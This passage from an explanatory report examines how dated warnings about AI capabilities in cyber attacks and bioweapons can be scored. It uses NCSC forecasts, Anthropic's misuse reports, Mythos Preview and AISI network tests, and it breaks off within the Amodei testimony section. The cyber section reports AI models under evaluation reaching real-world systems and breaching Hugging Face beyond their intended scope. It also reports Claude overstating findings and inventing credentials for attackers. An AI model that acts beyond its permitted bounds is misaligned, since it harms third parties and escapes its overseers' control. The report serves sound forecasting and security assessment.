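# Track records of dated AI capability warnings and their effect on later credibility

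## What is a dated capability warning, and how is one scored?

A capability warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) can, or will be able to, do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or guide a beginner through making a pathogen. A dated warning also states a year, period or deadline. Once that time has passed, someone can decide whether the forecast event happened. Forecasters call this decision the warning's resolution, and if someone wrote a test for it in advance, they call that test the resolution criteria.

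Since 2019, AI companies, government officials and forecasters have issued dated capability warnings about cyber attacks, biology, and AI that acts and does research on its own. Other people devote money and attention to protection as a result, and they may be less willing to listen to a warner whose dates keep passing without the predicted event. The methods for scoring these warnings come largely from meteorology, where forecasters have argued since the 1880s about how to grade a yes-or-no forecast of a rare event.

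### Capability, use and harm

Public debate often conflates the claims that AI can do X, that people will use AI to do X, and that harm Y will follow. Only the first is a capability warning. For example, a laboratory test can settle whether an AI system can write working ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Whether criminals adopt the system depends on its price and on the tools they already have. Whether hospitals then lose more money depends on their backups and on how much defenders use AI themselves.

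Each claim therefore needs its own evidence and can be false even if the others are true. A year with few or no attacks is weak evidence against a capability warning, partly because the warning may have led people to prevent the harm, a difficulty that researchers call the preparedness paradox. A wave of attacks is also weak evidence that the warning was right, because the attackers may have succeeded without AI.

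*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. It separates the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in widely available products and from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. However, outsiders learn of a new capability only when the company publishes a test or releases the system, so a scorer usually has to date the event by the first public evidence, and some warnings will seem to have come true later than they did.

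### The parts of a scorable warning

A warning that a stranger could score states a capability, a threshold, the people who can use the capability, a date, a probability and any conditions. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% probability that, by 31 December 2027, an AI system on public sale, with its developer's safeguards off, will enable people with no training in computer security to complete half the tasks in a named intrusion test.

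Few real warnings are so complete. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 January 2024, is comparatively full. Much of it concerns "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet.

| Part | What it fixes | What the NCSC gave |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The task AI can do or help with | Reconnaissance, phishing, malware, movement inside a network, data theft |
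| Threshold | How well or how often | Four grades, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift" |
| Users | Who gains the ability | Three groups, from highly capable states to novice criminals |
| Date | When to check | The next two years |
| Probability | How sure the warner is | Set phrases such as "almost certainly" and "highly likely" |
| Conditions | What the warner takes for granted | No significant breakthrough in transformative AI |

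The threshold is the weak part because the NCSC attached no measure to its grades. Two readers could disagree about whether criminals had gained "moderate uplift" or "uplift". The NCSC did give a rise in the number, complexity and impact of cyber operations as a sign that attackers had used AI effectively. But that sign concerns use and harm rather than capability, and attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

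The best-known AI warning is at the other extreme. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement on AI risk. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement consisted of that one sentence and a preamble about opening up discussion of severe risks.

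The sentence has no date or probability, and it describes no capability or threshold. If nothing terrible has happened by 2050, the signatories could still have been right, since a risk can be real and worth reducing without ever coming about. If a catastrophe does happen, they will not have forecast it for any particular time or with any particular confidence. Their claim is about priorities, which may be quite proper for a statement meant to start a discussion, but it means nobody can fairly score the statement as a hit or a false alarm.

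### Words for probability

British officials state probabilities in a fixed vocabulary, the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
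| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The ranges imply how often a scorer should expect judgements to turn out false. If analysts use "highly likely" correctly, between one and two in ten of the judgements they describe that way will be false, so one failure doesn't show that they misused the term. Under the guidance, analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. This rating describes how sound the evidence is, not how probable the event is, so a judgement can be "likely" with low confidence.

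The UK government prefers words on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too exact. But in *Value of Precision* (2017), Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard and his co-authors rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the broad bands that verbal terms stand for, including terms recommended to intelligence analysts, and found that the rounding consistently lost accuracy. Words are also easily misread without the table that defines them. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most respondents' readings of a "real possibility" ran from about 20% to 80%. A newspaper reader who sees the yardstick's similar phrase "realistic possibility" cannot tell that it covers only ten percentage points. *Verbal probabilities* notes that readings also shift with the severity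 of the hazard, which is a particular worry when the hazard is a pandemic.

"May", "might" and "could" are worse, because they exclude no outcome. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, object that a forecaster who uses them "could or might or may be saying almost anything". The UK guidance also treats "might" without a stated likelihood as improper. In AI warnings, "could" is also ambiguous. "By 2026 AI could design a toxin" may mean that AI will have the ability by then, which a test can check, or only that it might, which no test can refute. The sentence can be scored only if the context favours the first reading.

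### Hits, false alarms and missed events

Once the wording is settled, each occasion falls into one cell of a two-by-two table of warnings and events. The standard example is John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, who forecast tornadoes for 18 American districts in the spring of 1884. His totals are in brackets and come from CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page by an Australian weather and climate research centre.

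| | Event happened | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Hit (28) | False alarm (72) |
| **No warning** | Missed event (23) | Correct negative (2,680) |

Finley reported that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts were correct, and the pooled figure was 96.6%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that G. K. Gilbert pointed out the fallacy within two months. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 98.2% of occasions. When an event is rare, correct forecasts that it won't happen account for most of the percentage correct.

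Two other scores measure false alarms directly. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false alarms, which for Finley was 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which a warning was issued anyway, which for Finley was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. His record therefore looks poor by the first measure and excellent by the second. Specialists also confuse the two. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction whose authors had confused the terms themselves, found that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals used them inconsistently with their accepted definitions.

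Only the ratio can be calculated in practice for AI warnings, because nobody can count the occasions when no one warned of a dangerous AI capability and none appeared. Finley could count the times he forecast no tornado and none came, because he had a fixed number of districts and forecast periods. The ratio leaves out missed events, so a person can avoid a bad score by never warning of anything. It also depends on which warnings a compiler includes, so a selective list of failed predictions can produce almost any figure.

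Finley's trial resembles the scoring of AI warnings in two more ways. His forecasts described conditions as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, but he scored them by whether a funnel cloud appeared. This is close to scoring a capability warning by whether harm followed. He also admitted that his network of more than 800 reporting stations was too thin to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that no one reported. An attacker's use of AI may go unnoticed in the same way.

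### Calibration and the Brier score

The two-by-two table treats every warning as a flat "yes". Warnings that give probabilities need a finer test. A single outcome is rarely enough to judge such a warning, because an event with an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five, so scorers look at a set of forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. By the standard in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, about 20% of the forecasts made at 0.20 should come true, about 30% of those made at 0.30, and so on.

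The Brier score puts a number on the errors. For each forecast the scorer takes the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the difference, and averages over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a warner gives 80% to each of ten events and six of them happen. Each of the six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other four adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.80 and the average is 0.28. If the warner had said 60% throughout, the six events that happened would have added 0.16 each and the other four 0.36 each, for an average of 0.24. Saying 50% throughout would have averaged 0.25, which is also better than the score for 80%.

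The difference between 0.28 and 0.24 comes from poor calibration, because the warner was 0.2 too high and 0.2 squared is 0.04. The flat 60% forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one event from another. Another forecaster might give 80% to five of the ten events, of which four happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.20. A good score requires both calibration and some ability to separate likelier events from less likely ones.

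Small samples limit what these scores can show. If ten independent events each had an 80% chance, six or fewer would still happen about 12% of the time, so the warner in the example may have been unlucky. Rare events can make forecasters look better than they are, as CAWCR cautions in its general guide to verification. Someone who gives 1% to events that happen once in a hundred times scores about 0.01 with no skill. Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-range, loosely defined ones.

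### Vague events, conditions and changing measures

It is often unclear whether a forecast event happened. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried to score political forecasts exactly as published. They extracted 237 forecast events from 14 documents, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. Several readers estimated the probability each text conveyed. Raters who had not seen the texts then judged whether each event had happened, on a five-step scale from true to false with "I don't know" in the middle.

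The method worked fairly well. The raters' judgements produced a verdict on 187 of the events, and the observed frequencies differed from the inferred probabilities by 0.11 on average. But about a fifth of the events dropped out. In one case, three readers of the same text inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

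Lehner and colleagues left out forecasts that depended on some other event, and conditions make AI warnings hard to score too. If the condition never holds, the warning is never tested. The condition that most often causes problems is "without safeguards". It can mean that a developer has switched off a model's refusals, in which case only the developer or an outside tester with special access can check the claim, because the public sees the safeguarded product. It can also mean that governments take no action, and then almost any new law gives the warner an excuse if the prediction fails. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should separate judgements based on information from those based on assumptions, and work out what follows if an assumption fails. A reader of the NCSC's 2024 assessment needs this to decide whether some later advance was the "significant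 breakthrough" that its analysts had assumed would not happen.

Even a precise warning can become hard to score if it relies on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks that developers and researchers use to track AI progress. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues describe how GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, in 2020, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Later models then clustered in the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguished them. Researchers respond by making new versions, but a threshold on the old version may not represent the same level of capability on the new one.

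Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 to see how serious this is. One test compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the research organisation METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. Across the seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, a rough estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio held generally, the change of version would shorten the apparent doubling time of a steady trend by about 17%, and the trend would reach a forecast threshold sooner with no change in the systems themselves. For MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found that the answer depended on the mathematical scale chosen for the comparison.

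The audit also depends heavily on METR's programme, which produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, so errors in METR's tasks or methods could affect most of them at once. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR time horizon and a published estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model), so forecasts that derive one from the other are fragile. Costa chose the 62 systems by hand, so the percentages describe only that sample.

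Costa recommends that a dated forecast report its exact target, the benchmark and version, the specific system with its tools and computing budget, the data behind the trend, the dependence among its sources, and a fixed procedure for testing the method on past data. Few public officials will ever include all of that in a warning. Naming the version is the easiest item and probably the most useful to a scorer, but it helps only if someone keeps running the old version on new systems.

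### Seven verdicts

Hits and false alarms are too coarse for warnings that span years, so each dated warning gets one of seven verdicts:

- **Came true early:** the event happened before the stated year or period, or well ahead of a "by" deadline.
- **On time:** it happened within the stated period or close to the deadline.
- **Late:** it happened, but after the deadline.
- **Partly:** some of what the warner forecast happened, for instance the capability but only for experts, or only below the threshold.
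- **Not at all:** the deadline has passed and the event has not happened.
- **Not yet due:** the deadline lies ahead and the event has not happened.
- **Cannot be scored:** the warning lacks a part that the verdict needs, its condition never held, or no public evidence can decide the matter.

A warning counts as a hit if the capability arrives early or on time, although an early arrival may come before people have finished the defences they planned for the stated date. It counts as a false alarm at the deadline if the capability arrives late or not at all. These are different mistakes, because a late arrival means the warning was right about the capability but wrong about the speed, and "not at all" can become "late" with the next model release. Partly true warnings are neither hits nor false alarms, so counting them all as hits, then all as false alarms, gives a range for the false alarm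 ratio. The ratio excludes warnings that are not yet due or cannot be scored.

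## How have warnings about AI and cyber attacks turned out?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has twice forecast the effect of AI on cyber attacks in enough detail to score. Its January 2024 assessment covered the next two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. Both use the official probability yardstick, and both combine warnings that AI would make attacks worse with reassurances that certain kinds of attack were still unlikely. The reassurances can be scored too, as correct negatives if the event doesn't happen and as missed events if it does.

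### The forecasts as probabilities

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95%) increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It thought AI was "likely" (55% to 75%) to add to the threat from ransomware. It called more advanced uses of AI "unlikely" (25% to 35%) before 2025. It also judged it "highly likely" (80% to 90%) that only groups with good training data, expertise and money would manage the more sophisticated uses.

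In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC gave a 25% to 35% chance that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" would be developed by 2027. It wrote that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. It gave an 80% to 90% chance that the most significant development would be AI-assisted vulnerability research (finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them), and the same chance that AI intrusion tools would spread to more states and groups. It also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", meaning a 55% to 75% chance.

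The last forecast is compatible with the reassurance about automation, even though it seems to undercut it. Suppose full automation had a 30% chance and could happen only through a surprise, which had a 65% chance. Once a surprise had occurred, the chance of full automation would be 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. A security manager who remembered only the word "unlikely" would not have known that a surprise raised the chance from 30% to 46%.

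"To 2027" could mean up to the first or the last day of that year. The NCSC's later usage favours the last day. In November 2026 it forecast AI attacks on critical infrastructure "by 2028", and the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), gave the timeframe as "within two years", which runs to November 2028. If "to 2027" is read the same way, the May 2025 forecasts still have about a year to run.

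The January 2024 forecasts also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. Models improved greatly by January 2026, but it would be a stretch to say they met this definition. The NCSC expected a breakthrough to affect malware and "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws that the software's makers have not yet fixed and probably don't know about. A breakthrough would have made attacks worse, so it could excuse a forecast that understated the threat, but hardly one that overstated it.

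### What the incident counts can show

In 2024 the NCSC proposed a rise in the number and impact of operations as a sign. Its annual reviews allow a rough check on this, since they give the number of incidents in which the NCSC helped the victim and the number it rated as nationally significant. The figures for 2026 come from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

| Year to 31 August | Incidents with NCSC support | Nationally significant |
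|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The two-year forecast ran from January 2024 to January 2026. In the first part of that period, the total number of incidents barely changed while the number of nationally significant ones more than doubled, which appears to strongly support the prediction about impact. The number of nationally significant incidents then fell by 61% in a year when AI models became far better at hacking. Anyone who cites the 2025 figure as proof of the forecast needs to explain why the 2026 figure doesn't count against it.

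Neither the incident counts nor the methods of attack show whether the warnings were right. The counts cover only incidents that came to one agency's attention in one country, and they depend on what victims report and how officials grade it. There is also no way to compare them with the same years without AI. Constantin reported that most successful attacks in the latest year still used known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. But the NCSC had forecast that AI would mostly improve existing methods, and a phishing email written by AI is recorded as phishing.

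The agency itself thought the forecast was coming true within its first year. In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) said criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, and its press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*, made the same observation and mentioned the January assessment. The NCSC was judging its own forecast, and although it may well be correct, since it sees classified intelligence, outsiders cannot check. They therefore cannot use the public record to score the claim to which the agency gave a probability of at least 95%, or the claim about AI's contribution to ransomware.

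### Advanced uses and the 2025 espionage campaign

No well-documented case of advanced AI use in cyber attacks had appeared by the end of 2024, so the NCSC's reassurance that such uses were unlikely before 2025 held up, as far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies can tell. The NCSC did not define "advanced", though its examples included malware that evades detection. If the forecast is treated as a 30% probability of advanced use, its Brier score is 0.09, which is good.

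In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a single criminal had used its coding tool in a data-extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November it reported a larger operation, which it had detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. It also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Some outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to verify its account.

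If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign fits the NCSC's May 2025 forecast fairly well. The agency expected skilled attackers to automate parts of an attack and remain involved, and these attackers did, although 80% to 90% is a larger share than most readers would have pictured. The campaign fits the January 2024 forecast less well. The NCSC argued then that sophisticated use would depend on training AI with high-quality data, which few groups had, but the spies used a commercial model. They were skilled and presumably well funded, so the forecast about who would benefit was right in their case. However, the extortion campaign suggests that one criminal could also do a lot without a state's resources.

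The January assessment also underestimated how much AI would help criminals make hacking tools. It predicted only "minimal uplift" for organised criminals in malware and exploits, and expected AI to help them mainly with social engineering. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was offensive tooling, such as writing malware, at 67.3% of accounts, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). At best, this only suggests that the assessment was too low, because the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, on a service popular for coding, and the malware they tried to write may not have worked.

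### Vulnerability research and Claude Mythos Preview

The NCSC's forecast about vulnerability research came true less than a year after the agency published it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had discovered serious flaws by the thousand, and that no major web browser or operating system was free of them. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws first.

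Outsiders could check parts of this. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser and credited Mythos Preview with finding them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could defeat a well-protected target.

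AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, raised a different doubt. Its researchers gave small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code, and the models recognised some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that no single model is essential, and finding a flaw in an isolated passage is much easier than searching an entire operating system for it. Still, the test suggests that some of the capability existed before April but went unnoticed because few people had built the surrounding system a model needs for such a search. This supports the NCSC's forecast and weakens the idea of a sudden jump.

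New Zealand's NCSC warned in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that models of this kind look set to change the threat to organisations considerably. The effects on software maintenance were visible by the autumn. In November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These patches make software safer once people install them, and they are good evidence of AI's ability to find flaws, but they reveal little about attacks.

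### The companies' own risk levels

AI developers also issue a kind of capability warning when they assign a model to a risk level. OpenAI's April 2025 policy has two levels for cyber security. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is "Critical" if it can, among other things, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation and set no formal threshold.

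OpenAI's "High" level is close to the event that the NCSC called unlikely a month later. In December 2025 OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach that level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High", but said it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold. This was a precautionary safeguard, which a company applies because it cannot rule out a capability. A scorer should not count the decision as a hit, because OpenAI did not claim that the model had the capability. The decision does show that, nine months into the NCSC's forecast period, one leading developer no longer felt able to rule out the event.

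### Did an accidental breach settle the May 2025 forecast?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was one of several such episodes. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

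There is a good case that the breach resolved the forecast. The NCSC had called the *development* of fully automated attacks unlikely, which is a claim about ability, and the models got into a real company's systems without a human attacker steering them. Nobody intended to harm Hugging Face, which matters for blame and the law but hardly for ability, because a model that can break into a company when nobody wants it to can presumably do the same for someone who does. An accidental demonstration might even be more convincing than a planned one, since nobody arranged the target to suit the model.

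The opposite case relies on the rest of the passage. The NCSC was assessing the threat from hostile states and criminals, and its next sentence is about skilled attackers needing to stay involved. An evaluation that goes wrong is not an attack in that sense. Its staff also supply the model, the computing power and the task, all of which an attacker would have to arrange. The NCSC also wrote "advanced", and Martin reported that in most of the summer's cases the models got in through basic means. An intrusion of that kind is not advanced, even if a model carries it out from end to end.

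This last objection is the strongest, and it means that the July breach should not settle the forecast alone. Later evidence deals with much of it. AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which took five months to make and in which its staff planted no flaw for the models to find. It tested three models with their cyber safeguards off, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) gives the results:

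| Model | Complete solutions | Median cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |

The fastest solution took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the two successful models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its networks before, and this answers the complaint about basic methods. In response to the results, the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December.

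The test had limits. Zero Energy had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had planned, but it did not give them login details. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It also thought defenders would probably be able to detect the attempt.

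The NCSC's May 2025 reassurance was about the development of an advanced attack that runs from start to finish without a person, not about reliable success against alert defenders, so these limits don't settle whether it was right. That ability existed by December 2026, which makes the reassurance wrong as a capability forecast. If it is read as a 30% probability, its Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a coin-flip forecast. As a forecast of what hostile groups would do, it can't be scored yet because its deadline hasn't passed. One failure of this kind isn't enough to show that the NCSC is poorly calibrated.

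### Attacks on real networks in late 2026

For several months, the models were capable of far more harm than anyone observed. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence. It gave the timeline as "not years, it is months". By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but, as Martin noted, nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still reported no matching rise in exploitation when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November.

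Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion, often with cheap open models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The two NCSC statements can both be true, since AI-assisted attacks can become more common even if total exploitation does not keep pace with the number of newly found flaws, but either one alone would mislead a reader.

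The details support the cautious half of the NCSC's record. These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, but they added speed, persistence and low cost. This is close to the agency's forecast in both assessments that more attackers would have better versions of existing methods. The Five Eyes warning is harder to judge because it didn't specify an end date for "months" or a way to measure "transform". The abilities of attackers and defenders did change within half a year, but the effect on the number of successful attacks is still unclear, so it seems fairest to say that the warning has partly come true.

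### The forecasts to 2028

A newer official assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. In its annual review, published the same month, the agency called it "highly likely" (an 80% to 90% chance) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reported. It gave the same probability to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in cyber operations by then. Earlier in the year, it had assessed that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a page from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

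The ransomware forecast will be easier to check than most because a single attack would confirm it, but investigators would have to establish that the malware was "AI-powered" and the NCSC would have to make that finding public. The forecast is also about use and harm rather than capability, so the preparedness paradox applies to it.

The December blog post makes a forecast that is more purely about capability and has a shorter deadline. It says open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will likely match the Zero Energy results during 2027. AISI's work suggests that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so they would match the results between March and May 2027 if the lag holds. A scorer could check the forecast by running an open-weight model on the same network.

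One judgement in the November review may already be too conservative. Burrows (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, that the NCSC expected attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. Four weeks later, news broke that models had done original security research on Zero Energy. Attackers may still prefer old flaws, which are plentiful and easy to exploit, so the NCSC could still be right about what attackers will do.

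### Verdicts

The forecasters described likelihood in words, and the table shows the yardstick's percentage range for each term. When a claim is reassuring, the percentage is still the chance the forecaster gave that the event in the first column would happen.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NCSC, January 2024** | | | |
| AI raises the volume and impact of attacks (at least 95%) | January 2026 | Serious incidents rose, then fell; AI's share unknown | Cannot be scored |
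| AI adds to the ransomware threat (55–75%) | January 2026 | AI's share unknown | Cannot be scored |
| Advanced uses arrive (25–35%) | End of 2024 | No well-documented case | Correct negative |
| Only skilled, well-resourced groups manage sophisticated uses (80–90%) | January 2026 | A state-backed group ran the largest known case; a lone criminal also ran a major campaign | Partly |
| **NCSC, May 2025** | | | |
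| Vulnerability research is the main AI development (80–90%) | 2027 | Mythos Preview; record patching | On time |
| AI intrusion tools reach more states and groups (80–90%) | 2027 | Criminals and states using the same AI tools | On time |
| Technical surprise (55–75%) | 2027 | A sharp rise in ability, but no test for "surprise" | Cannot be scored |
| Development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks (25–35%) | 2027 | Two models succeeded on an undefended test network | Missed event as to capability; not yet due as to use |
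| **Five Eyes, June 2026** | | | |
| AI transforms cyber attack and defence | "Months" | Abilities changed; effect on successful attacks unclear | Partly |
| **NCSC, November and December 2026** | | | |
| AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure (80–90%) | 2028 | – | Not yet due |
| Open-weight models match the Zero Energy results (55–75%) | End of 2027 | – | Not yet due |

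Three warnings in the table count towards the false alarm ratio: two hits and the Five Eyes warning, which was partly true. The ratio is zero if the Five Eyes warning counts as a hit and one in three if it counts as a false alarm. This is a very small sample, and all three warnings concern the same burst of progress in 2026. They also come from intelligence agencies that choose their words carefully. The ratio might be much higher if the list included every security company's predictions.

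Where the NCSC was clearly wrong, it underestimated AI. In January 2024 it overestimated how much specialist data and expertise attackers would need before AI could help them with more than phishing, and in May 2025 it gave too little weight to full automation. Both mistakes came from assuming that the limits of current models would last for the whole forecast period. The agency did hedge, stating in 2024 that it assumed no breakthrough and in 2025 that a surprise was likely, but it didn't say how much either caveat should change its other probabilities.

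## How have warnings about AI and biological weapons turned out?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known dated warning about AI and biology in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His warning is harder to score than one about hacking. Researchers can have a model attack a simulated company network from start to finish, but they cannot run a comparable test of a biological weapon, so the evidence comes from substitutes such as exams, written plans and laboratory exercises with harmless materials.

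### What Amodei forecast

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity specialists. Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces" unless "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were in place. He warned that this could give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

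Amodei's warning has a capability, a condition and a period for checking it, from July 2025 to July 2026. He gave no probability, and "substantial risk" could mean a wide range of figures, so how well he judged the risk depends on which one he meant. If a reader takes it as 20% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.04, which is very good. At 60% it is 0.36, which is poor. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.16.

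The warning's condition also makes it hard to judge. By mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had put special protections on their strongest models, so one could argue that the warning was never tested. It is more useful to read the condition as meaning that models should be tested with their safeguards off, because Amodei also told the senators that bad actors might steal a model, build their own or repurpose an open one.

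"Missing pieces" is also ambiguous. Amodei described them as knowledge, which an exam can test. But he was worried about how many people could do the work, and a person who knows the right answers may still be unable to do it. A fair score has to consider both knowledge and ability.

### How the claim became shorter

Amodei was among the first to shorten the warning. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left the condition out of his spoken statement, so a reporter who worked only from the hearing would not have heard it. He also said that AI would be "enabling many more actors to carry out" large-scale attacks, which is closer to a claim about harm than his written sentence about technical capability. Before Amodei spoke, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already shortened the timeline, saying that a number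 of the witnesses had put it at two years and that it might be less.

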